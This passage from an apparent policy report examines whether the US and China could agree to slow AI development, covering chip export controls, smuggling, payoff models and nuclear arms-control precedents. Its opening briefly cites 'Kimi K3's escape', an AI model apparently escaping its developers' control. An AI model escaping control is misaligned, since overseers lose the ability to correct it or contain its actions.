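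Anything that lowered Beijing's confidence in its own laboratories would therefore do more to encourage a joint pause than another American warning about American models. Kimi K3's escape and Chinese institutes' safety testing of Chinese models are examples. Warnings about what American laboratories might do could backfire by giving China another reason to develop the technology first. Likewise, if American officials decided that the real danger was a careless Chinese laboratory, they would conclude that winning the race was the safest course. Both countries would then race harder the more they feared a catastrophe.

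## Do chip export controls make a US–China agreement more likely or less?

Chip export controls probably make it easier for the United States to slow down and harder to get China to do the same. By widening the gap in compute, they give the United States more time for safety work. But they also give China more to gain from racing, and a reason to fear that any agreement would keep it in second place. The United States could offer to lift the controls in return for restraint. So far it has eased them in return for other things, such as access to Chinese minerals.

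### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Biden administration began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell there. A second package in October 2023 closed loopholes in the chip and machine rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Rules in December 2024 covered more machines and many more Chinese companies. In January 2025, the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have made it harder for chips to reach China through other countries.

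The Trump administration has loosened and tightened the controls several times. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, then let sales resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In May 2025 it dropped the Diffusion Rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation, according to the research company Kharon. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into practice in January, replacing a presumption that such licences would be refused with case-by-case review.

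Later in 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. According to Quartz (2026), dropping the Diffusion Rule seemed to have left a gap that let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. On 31 May the bureau said in guidance that such sales had needed a licence since 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

The biggest change came on 16 November, when the bureau stopped letting Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre that serves companies based in China with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 H100s, or less than 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Data centres that already serve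 such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

Two days later, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* reported that the company had given up even its permitted sales (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

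Congress may soon make some of the controls harder to reverse. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the plan needed. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill.

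### Why the controls take years to bite

Chip controls do little at first because the laggard keeps the chips it already has. Suppose China has 10 units of compute. Without controls, it would add 10 units in the first year and 2.5 times as many in each later year. The controls cut these additions by 80%.

| China's compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No controls** | 20 | 45 | 107.5 |
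| **Controls** | 12 | 17 | 29.5 |
| **Controls, but China bought the first year's chips in advance** | 20 | 25 | 37.5 |

After one year of controls, China has 60% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after three years it has 27%. If it stockpiles chips before the controls start, the loss comes about a year later. Developers also need time to install chips and train models on them, so the effect on models comes later still.

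Controls on chipmaking machines work even more slowly. A factory can keep using the machines it has, so it falls behind only as foreign competitors move on to better ones. But the effect lasts longer, because a country must learn to build extremely complicated equipment itself to escape the controls.

### What the controls have done

There is good evidence that China is short of chips. In November 2025, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, said that the best Chinese-made chips were 60–70% as good as the ones Nvidia was making in 2022 (Chivvis and Kahl 2025, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*). Somala and Bye estimated that Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

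Chinese developers have complained about the shortage themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, and never money. Moonshot turned away new subscribers in July 2026, which is better evidence than any interview because the company lost sales by doing so.

Part of the compute gap exists because American companies have much more money to spend on chips. But China has plenty of electricity and its developers have more customers than they can serve, so without the export controls they would almost certainly have bought many more Nvidia chips.

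There is much less evidence that the controls have held back Chinese models. Kahl estimated that the American lead had shrunk from one or two years to months while the controls were in force. The delay shown in the table and the loopholes could explain some of this, but that explanation gets weaker every year. In Raschka's data, the lead was still only about three months in December 2026, more than four years after the first controls. China might have been level or ahead without the controls, but nobody can test this.

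Huawei's chips are also becoming more useful. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But serving users is easier than training a frontier model. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, then gone back to Nvidia's for training. Even if Huawei's chips can only serve users, they free Nvidia chips for training.

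### Smuggled and rented chips

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, nearly nine times the power that Horinger's computers use. Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics, in which China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures but not in Taiwan's exports to China.

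This shows that servers reach China indirectly, but not that they contain restricted chips, since the trade category also includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. They found that shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000–450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs, and that prices jumped in 2026. They estimate that at least $11 billion worth of AI chips took such routes that year. Some of China's 2026 hardware imports may have been legal H200s, but the January rule required those to be tested in the United States, so they probably don't explain the expensive shipments from Malaysia.

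US officials also suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* includes a headline linking a former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion of Nvidia sales to China.

The November rule should close some of these routes. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since then, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI (2026). Nvidia said it would require companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

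Smuggling also makes an agreement harder to verify. Under a limit on compute, inspectors would need to know how many chips each side has, and China would have to declare chips it was not supposed to own. A promise not to punish past smuggling might be necessary to get an honest count.

Enforcing the controls could help with verification too, because tools that locate chips and identify their users would be useful under any agreement on compute. The Chip Security Act, one of the three pending bills, would require location checks. But China is unlikely to trust tools that only Americans control. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and cited American proposals to track chips.

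### Does a longer lead make restraint easier?

Supporters of the controls argue that a longer lead would let the United States slow down without losing, and they hope that China would then slow down as well. Roussel and colleagues' formulas support only the first claim. The table extends their example by doubling the capability gap from 0.2 to 0.4. Racing still carries a 15% risk, and *C* is again the cost of a catastrophe.

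| *C* for both states | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | Both race (15% risk of catastrophe) | Leader pauses, laggard races (3%) |
| **1** | Leader pauses, laggard races (7%) | Leader pauses, laggard races (3%) |
| **2** | Both pause (0%) | Leader pauses, laggard races (3%) |
| **3** | Both pause (0%) | Both pause (0%) |

With the wider gap, the leader pauses at any *C*, even if the laggard keeps racing, because it will probably win anyway. But the laggard now joins the pause only if its *C* is above 2.10, up from 1.57. If the two states are not very afraid of a catastrophe, the controls make the world much safer without any agreement. If they are somewhat more afraid, the controls prevent an agreement that would have eliminated the risk.

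So controls are better justified as a way to let the leader slow down alone than as a way to reach an agreement. That justification depends on the leader actually slowing down, and the United States has a poor record of doing so. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for global dominance, and American developers have mostly used their extra compute to go faster. The main exception is the informal licensing system for frontier models.

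The US lead in models may also be too short to use for safety work. If the United States paused for six months to do that work, a Chinese developer three months behind could overtake it. Export controls could make such a pause possible only by producing a much longer lead, and so far they have not.

Hostility can cancel out some of the benefit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 gave a safety level of 0.25. If controls raised the lead to 0.22 but also raised enmity to 1, the safety level would fall to 0.22. A large enough increase in the lead would outweigh any increase in enmity, since enmity cannot exceed 1. The most dangerous controls are therefore those that annoy China without slowing it much.

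### Does China expect to stay second?

The controls may also change what China thinks it would lose by coming second. A government could accept second place more easily if it expected to buy the winner's technology, but the controls suggest that the winner would refuse to sell. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this expectation raises *W*, the winner's advantage, which makes the laggard less willing to join a pause even if the controls don't affect anyone's capability.

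China has some grounds for this expectation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the Biden administration's approach as containment, partly driven by a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It also mentions the "entente strategy" that Amodei described in 2024, in which democracies would restrict their rivals' access to chips, and authoritarian countries would later become liberal democracies in exchange for AI's benefits. The Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to accept a deal that requires it to give up power.

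The Trump administration's approach has been less consistent. David Sacks, who was its AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. That would give China access to advanced chips but also keep it dependent on them.

It is less clear that the controls have prevented cooperation. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argued in 2025 that American policy had blocked progress on an international safety regime and would continue to. But in September 2026 the two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" on the day the remote-access rule took effect, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The controls therefore do not prevent the two governments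 from talking or from making commitments that require little of them. Their effect on a demanding commitment, such as a limit on frontier training, could be very different.

Transformer also reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the American plan's opening line made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. One remark about a policy document is only weak evidence about the export controls.

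### Has the pressure made China more self-sufficient?

China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls began in 2022, but they have given its chipmakers a large protected market. Beijing has even tried to keep foreign chips out. In August 2025, soon after the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials urged companies not to use the chip. This suggests Beijing was willing to accept less compute in the short run to become self-sufficient sooner.

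For now, though, Huawei has enough demand for its chips, but its manufacturer lacks the advanced machines to make more of them. Chip controls encourage Chinese self-sufficiency by increasing demand for Chinese chips, while machine controls slow it by limiting supply. If the United States wanted to delay self-sufficiency as long as possible, it would sell chips and withhold machines, which is roughly what the January 2026 rule did. The AI Overwatch Act would undo part of this.

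The United States can offer China less in an agreement as China's own chips improve, so the speed of that improvement matters. If Somala and Bye's forecast for Huawei is right, American chips will remain valuable to China for several more years.

### The rare-earth retaliation of 2025

China has answered the controls with its own, mostly on minerals. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls.

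China's most effective response came on 4 April 2025, when it began to require licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, weapons and factory equipment. The Cairo Review describes the move as retaliation for American controls, but it came two days after Trump announced very large tariffs on most of the world, so chips were probably not the main cause. Shortages soon stopped production at some carmakers, and in July the United States allowed H20 sales again, in the exchange of chips for materials that Lutnick described.

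The second round had a clearer connection to export controls. At the end of September, the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its blacklists. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) quotes a lobbyist who warned that checking ownership records could slow American companies too. Ten days after the US extension, China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which would have covered some products made abroad with Chinese materials. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side agreed to suspend its new rules for a year. The Federal Register (2025) records the American suspension, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

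This episode supports the claim that controls invite retaliation. It also shows that the retaliation worked, because China got relief without giving up anything on AI. China has therefore learned that it can trade minerals for chips, which makes it less likely to offer restraint. In November 2026, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule, saying the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

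The same leverage could help an agreement survive. A trailing country usually has no way to punish a leader that breaks its word, but China could stop shipping rare earths. That threat will weaken as other countries build their own mines and refineries, just as the American threat to withhold chips will weaken as Huawei's chips improve.

The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might retaliate much more severely, by moving against Taiwan, if it thought American companies were close to AGI, because their chips are made there. In Powell's model, the prospect of losing half of what is at stake is enough to deter a preventive attack, and a war over Taiwan could easily destroy that much. But the war would also cut off most of the American supply of chips, which the simple model leaves out, so the risk is hard to dismiss.

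### Can the United States trade the controls away?

A control could make restraint stable if China would lose something valuable by cheating. In the first section's example of a race with one side ahead, the laggard gets 4 from joint restraint and 5 from racing while the leader slows down. Suppose the leader also gives the laggard access to compute worth 1.5, and withdraws it if the laggard races. Keeping the agreement is then worth 5.5 to the laggard, more than the 5 it would get by racing. Even if providing access lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5, the leader still gets 8.5, more than the 8 it gets from a joint race.

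The form of access makes a large difference. Suppose the leader instead delivers chips at the start, which raise the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 35%. Keeping the agreement is again worth 5.5 to the laggard, but racing alone is now worth about 6.8 because it keeps the chips if it cheats, so delivering them has made cheating more attractive. Rented compute suits a bargain better because the owner can switch it off.

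The November rule restricts this kind of access. The government can still grant licences for rented compute and could make them depend on Chinese restraint, so a bargain is still possible. But an American official can withdraw a licence at any time, which protects the United States and makes the licence worth less to China than chips in its own data centres.

This brings back the commitment problem. In the example, the laggard keeps the agreement only if it thinks the probability *p* that the promised access will continue is more than two-thirds, because 4 + 1.5*p* must exceed 5. If it thinks the leader will never lift the control, *p* is zero and the control gives it no reason to agree to slow down, though the control may still physically slow its progress.

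Beijing has good reason to believe that the United States will lift controls, as the Trump administration did in July, November and December 2025, but less reason to believe that they will stay lifted. Washington suddenly halted exports of the H20, which had been legal, in April 2025, and the remote-access rule came after a year in which it had mostly been easing restrictions. The longest fixed suspension lasted one year, and the broader trade truce currently runs only until 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A year of access gives Beijing little reason to accept restraint that is meant to last a decade.

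American politics makes the promise weaker still. In September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over export controls while he was meeting Xi (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). By November, many Republicans also wanted tighter rules, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, Trump will be unable to offer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. But Congress could also make the promise more credible by writing into law that certain controls would end once inspectors confirmed a limit on Chinese training. Beijing would then have less reason to fear that one president would change course.

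The two governments could also reduce the need for trust by trading in small steps. Suppose China values each year of chip access at 1.5 and each year of restraint at −1. It would reject a ten-year limit in return for one year of access, but it could accept one year of each and renew the deal if both sides kept it. The 2025 suspensions worked roughly like this, and both governments knew how to undo them. AI restraint is harder to divide into small steps, because a breakthrough in a single year might decide the race, and the side that made it would have little reason to renew.

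## When have weaker powers accepted arms limits that left them behind?

Rivals of the leading nuclear power rejected such limits before they had the bomb and accepted some once they could deter an attack. The Soviet Union turned down an American plan in 1946, before its first bomb, and agreed to a freeze in 1972, when it had more missiles than the United States but fewer warheads. China denounced a test ban in 1963, a year before its first test, and signed a stricter one in 1996, when its arsenal was still a small fraction of the American one.

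### The Baruch Plan and the order of its stages

In early 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but a team of its consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer expected that situation to change profoundly within 5 to 20 years. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant that could make material for bombs.

The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946) proposed that the authority take control in stages, starting with raw materials, then production plants and finally explosives. The United States would reveal how to build a bomb only in the last stage, and the plan set no date for it to stop making bombs. The United States would have to share some secrets at the start, which might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

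According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants thought the timing of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. They also noted that if the plan broke down midway, the United States would be in a "favorable position" because it would still have plants on its own soil.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once controls and punishments were working. Under his plan, no country could veto a punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse.

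| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them | All states ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months |
| **Later** | The authority takes over the production plants | Committees work out how to share information and enforce the ban |
| **Last** | The United States gives up its bombs and reveals how to build them | States agree on a detailed system of control |
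| **If the deal collapses early** | The United States has its bombs and knows where the Soviet uranium is | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union may have a secret programme |

Both plans would have ended with no country owning a bomb. The American plan would have got there through a freeze, during which the United States kept its bombs while every other country gave up the means of making any. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have left after the early stages and lost little.

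Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time in a letter to President Truman, reproduced in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946). He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. He asked how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb, and urged a treaty with a definite sequence of events. Truman later asked him to resign.

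The American plan would also have required the Soviet Union to make an irreversible concession early in return for a partly reversible one later. Once inspectors had learned where the Soviet Union's uranium was, it could not have made that information secret again. The United States could have built more bombs after destroying its stockpile, provided it still had the engineers.

The Soviet plan had a worse flaw in that it contained no inspections, as American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm. The United States was also behind in ground forces. It was rapidly demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

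The Soviet position moved a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. In a speech printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko accepted that such bodies could make some decisions by majority vote. But he still wanted the ban to come first and wanted a veto over punishments. He argued that the United States was seeking a monopoly through its proposals and using its continued bomb production to put political pressure on other countries.

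The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan, the US proposal for international control of atomic energy, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the combined US and Soviet stock grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

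A fairer order of steps would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had launched a crash bomb programme in August 1945 and may never have wanted an agreement. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the American government had lost hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and was negotiating for propaganda. The episode is good evidence of what each side wanted the other to do first, but weak evidence that their disagreement over the order caused the plan to fail.

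### China and the test bans

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The same rule affected countries very differently. The United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out hundreds of tests and could continue underground. China had carried out none, and its first test would be above ground.

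China had warned Moscow in advance not to accept obligations on its behalf, according to an account in the University of Maryland's digital archive. On 31 July, China denounced the treaty as a "dirty fraud", as Taiwan Today records. It objected that the three powers were trying to consolidate their monopoly and restrict other countries, while the treaty left the three free to make, store and use nuclear weapons. China proposed instead to abolish all nuclear weapons and hold a world summit to discuss how, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*.

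Like Gromyko's plan, this was a demand for a common limit of zero nuclear weapons, made by a country that had none to destroy. China gave up little by making it, but that does not prove it was insincere, because a state without the bomb would be safer if nobody had one.

The Soviet Union replied in August that two or three bombs would not solve China's problem and would exhaust its economy, according to *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. It said in a statement that day that it would not have needed nuclear weapons if other countries had accepted a complete ban (Wilson Center, 1964).

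The test did not make China more eager to join the treaty. Papers Past's *Limited Test Ban* reports that in June 1966 the *People's Daily* rejected an American suggestion, linked to the treaty, of a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, calling it a fraud to draw China in. The American offer was one of the few inducements China received, and either side could have broken such a promise at any time.

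China's attitude had changed by the 1990s. In March 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but recognises five as nuclear powers. It then joined negotiations to ban all nuclear test explosions, seeking a "fair, reasonable and verifiable" treaty, according to a statement held by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. It kept testing during the talks. On 29 July 1996 it carried out its last test and issued a statement, circulated in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of China* (1996). Its moratorium on testing began the next day. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September but has never ratified it.

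The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so a ban on testing preserved a huge American lead in experience. But China no longer needed to catch up to be safe. A country that mainly wants to be able to retaliate gains much less from its second hundred warheads than from its first. In its statement, as summarised in Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, China said it now had an effective nuclear force for self-defence.

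This explains China's decision on the test ban better than its decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had missiles that could reach the United States by the early 1980s, about a decade before it joined that treaty, so security alone does not explain why it joined when it did. China also gave up little by joining, because the treaty set no limit on how many weapons the five recognised nuclear powers, including China, could have.

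Status is a plausible second reason for China to have accepted limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised only countries that had tested before 1967 as nuclear powers, so China joined as one of the five, while India, which first tested in 1974, could have joined only by giving up the bomb. In 1996 China also said that it was responding to the demands of many non-nuclear countries. But China could have had the same status when the treaty opened in 1968, and it stayed out for 24 years.

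By 1992, when China joined the treaty, its economy depended much more on foreign trade and technology, the Cold War was over, and France, the other nuclear power outside the treaty, had announced that it would join. China was also trying to repair its foreign relations after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. These circumstances fit the date better than security or rank does, but the official statements cannot show how much weight Chinese leaders gave to each.

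The final years before the test ban somewhat resemble the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe. The United States stopped testing in September 1992, and China continued for almost four years before stopping. The resemblance is only partial, because the American pause had more to do with the end of the Cold War and pressure from Congress than with waiting for China. Still, the United States could wait because nothing China learned from those tests threatened America's overall position. Waiting would be harder in AI if a few years of progress could decide the race.

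### The 1972 freeze on missiles

The Interim Agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States. It froze the number of long-range missile launchers each side had in service or under construction. Each side could add launchers on submarines, up to a limit, if it dismantled the same number of older ones. The submarine limits below come from the agreement's protocol, which the National Academies reproduce.

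| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Land-based launchers in 1972** | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| **Highest number of submarine launchers** | 710 | 950 |
| **Total after any replacements** | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| **Heavy bombers (no limit)** | about 450 | about 150 |
| **Long-range warheads (no limit)** | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |

The Soviet Union had more launchers and larger missiles, while the United States had more bombers and was well ahead in putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile. The agreement limited only the launchers, so the United States could keep adding warheads, and the Soviet Union kept its lead in missile numbers and could work on catching up in warheads.

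For the United States, the agreement also compared well with having no agreement. The Soviet Union had been building launchers quickly, whereas the United States had added no land-based ones since 1967 and had no new submarines due before the freeze expired. Without the freeze, the Americans would have faced more than 2,358 Soviet launchers. Although the table made them look like the losers, they gave up very little that they had planned to build.

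The agreement's short term also made it easier to agree on, as Fearon's work on bargaining would suggest. It was to last only five years, and the two governments promised that its terms would not prejudice those of a permanent agreement. Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces an account that calls it a "holding action" to allow further talks.

At the same time, the two countries signed a treaty that set equal limits on missile defences, allowing each to defend its capital and one missile field. But equal allowances can be worth different amounts to each side. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), attributed to the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, predicted that critics would object to this treaty too, arguing that nobody wanted a defence of Washington, while the defence of Moscow would also help against the smaller Chinese, British and French arsenals.

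The unequal launcher numbers were more controversial. The Senate approved the agreement by a large majority, but Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment urging the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. He worried mainly that the American lead in warheads would not last.

As a simplified example, suppose each American missile carried three warheads and each Soviet missile one. The limits would then allow 5,130 American warheads and 2,358 Soviet ones. If the Soviet Union learned to put three on each of its missiles, it would have 7,074. It began testing missiles with multiple warheads in 1973. The freeze protected the Soviet lead in missile numbers but didn't stop the Soviet Union from copying the American lead in warheads per missile. A limit on the number of AI chips would pose a similar problem, since the American advantage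 per chip could shrink while the number stayed fixed.

In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side. A treaty based on equal limits followed in 1979, but its critics pointed out that it let the Soviet Union keep about 300 very large missiles of a kind the United States did not have. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate never ratified the treaty, so it did not take effect, unlike the earlier unequal agreement. The two countries still largely observed the treaty's limits for several years.

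### Timing, equality and how far three cases can carry

The Soviet Union and China both refused limits that would have kept them from getting the bomb, and accepted limits only after they had it. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to stop a dangerous technology early. The Soviet Union signed its first test ban 14 years after its first nuclear test, and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 28 years after its own.

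Formal equality seems to have mattered less than each side's position while the agreement lasted. The Baruch Plan would have ended in equality and the 1963 ban applied to everyone, yet the trailing power rejected both. The 1972 freeze was openly unequal, but both sides accepted it because neither expected it to make them less safe. Unequal numbers are still hard to defend at home. The Senate disliked them even though the United States led in warheads, and Japan, which accepted a smaller fleet than Britain and America in 1922, left the naval treaties in the 1930s.

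These cases are a small and biased sample. More than 180 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, so most weaker states have accepted a permanent disadvantage. Some of them, such as South Korea, had begun work on a bomb. Many had an American alliance to protect them, and others had no nuclear-armed enemy. China today is a rival of the United States and cannot rely on its protection, so the Soviet Union in 1946 and China in 1963 are better comparisons. But these are only two decisions, both by governments already working on a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome in 1946, and recommend studying how the decisions came about more than how they ended.

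Nuclear weapons add little further security once a state can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. If so, China may never feel safe in second place in AI. But its nuclear weapons may already give it much of that safety, as Fearon's argument about AGI implies, and it could then accept an AI gap sooner than it accepted a nuclear one.

Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in 1946, and training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests and missile silos. These differences make an AI agreement harder. The danger also differs, which could make agreement easier or harder. A bomb in storage mainly threatens other countries, so neither Stalin nor Mao had much reason to fear his own. A laggard that feared losing control of its own AI would have a reason to stop that Stalin and Mao lacked.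 But if it insisted on catching up first, as they did, it would have to build the system that both sides feared.

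## How much of a trailing power's refusal is about rank and humiliation?

Concern about rank probably explains some of a trailing power's refusal, but less than its leaders tend to claim. An agreement that humiliates a state usually also weakens it, so it is hard to tell whether the state objects to the humiliation or to the loss of power.

Status is a state's rank as other states recognise it, which states value apart from the security or wealth it brings. Recognition is the treatment that confirms this rank, such as consulting a state on major decisions or holding it to the same rules as other great powers. *The Status of Status in World Politics* warns that scholars often confuse standing, a state's place in an order, with membership of a club, such as the great powers. Several states can be great powers but only one can be first, so a state may accept a lower standing in return for membership.

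Either concern can lead a state to refuse a deal that would leave it safer. In the first section's example of a race with one side ahead, the laggard gets 4 from joint restraint and 2 from a joint race. Suppose the treaty openly ranks the laggard second, and the loss of status lowers its payoff from restraint by 3, to 1. The laggard then prefers the race. If different wording reduced the loss to 1, restraint would be worth 3 and the laggard would sign, although it would still be tempted to cheat.

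If rank matters, offering a state equal formal status and visible respect should change its answer even when the material terms stay the same. If its answer changes only with the material terms, the state is probably citing humiliation to cover for another reason.

### How states respond to being ranked too low

*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) starts from social identity theory, which holds that people want their group to compare well with others. In Air University's summary, a state that feels ranked too low can imitate the leading states to gain admission to their club (mobility), try to equal or beat them (competition), or turn a supposed weakness into a strength (creativity). In AI, these might mean adopting the leader's safety rules, racing to the frontier, or becoming known for cheap open-weight models. On the usual reading, states compete when the club looks closed.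 Larson and Shevchenko's *Prestige Matters* (Belfer Center) concludes that China and Russia contribute more to global governance when they expect it to raise their prestige.

Steven Ward is more pessimistic. He argues that a rising state repeatedly denied the rank it wants may conclude that it can never get it, a condition he calls status immobility. It then stops asking for a larger share within the existing order and tries to overturn that order. The change happens through domestic politics, as Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues explain in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 27* (2019). Each rebuff makes the moderates' position harder to defend, until they change their minds, give way to hardliners or lose office. Larson and Shevchenko mostly treat the state as choosing a strategy, while Ward describes moderate leaders losing control of that choice.

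Michelle Murray puts more of the responsibility on the established powers. She argues that a rising state cannot be secure in its identity as a great power until others recognise it as one, and that rising states often build up visible military power to try to force this recognition. A leading power that treats the build-up as a threat and withholds recognition may then intensify the build-up.

Scholars also disagree about whether states fight for status out of calculation or anger. Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, argues that conflict can be an effective way to gain status, so a dissatisfied state may choose it deliberately. Joslyn Barnhart emphasises emotion, and defines humiliation as the response to a decline in status that the victim thinks is undeserved. A humiliated state may withdraw for years, acquire symbols of greatness such as nuclear weapons or a space programme,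 or attack someone weaker. In an AI race, a calculating state would stop racing if it could gain prestige more easily in another way, whereas an angry one might not.

### What the studies found

Barnhart tested her theory on records of conflicts between states. *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022) reports that states that had lost a war were 42% more likely to start a conflict in the following ten years than states that had not. "Conflict" here includes threats and displays of force as well as war. But a defeat also changes a country's economy, armed forces and politics, any of which could lead to later conflicts. In the same roundtable, Michael Masterson points out that the data contain no direct measure of humiliation.

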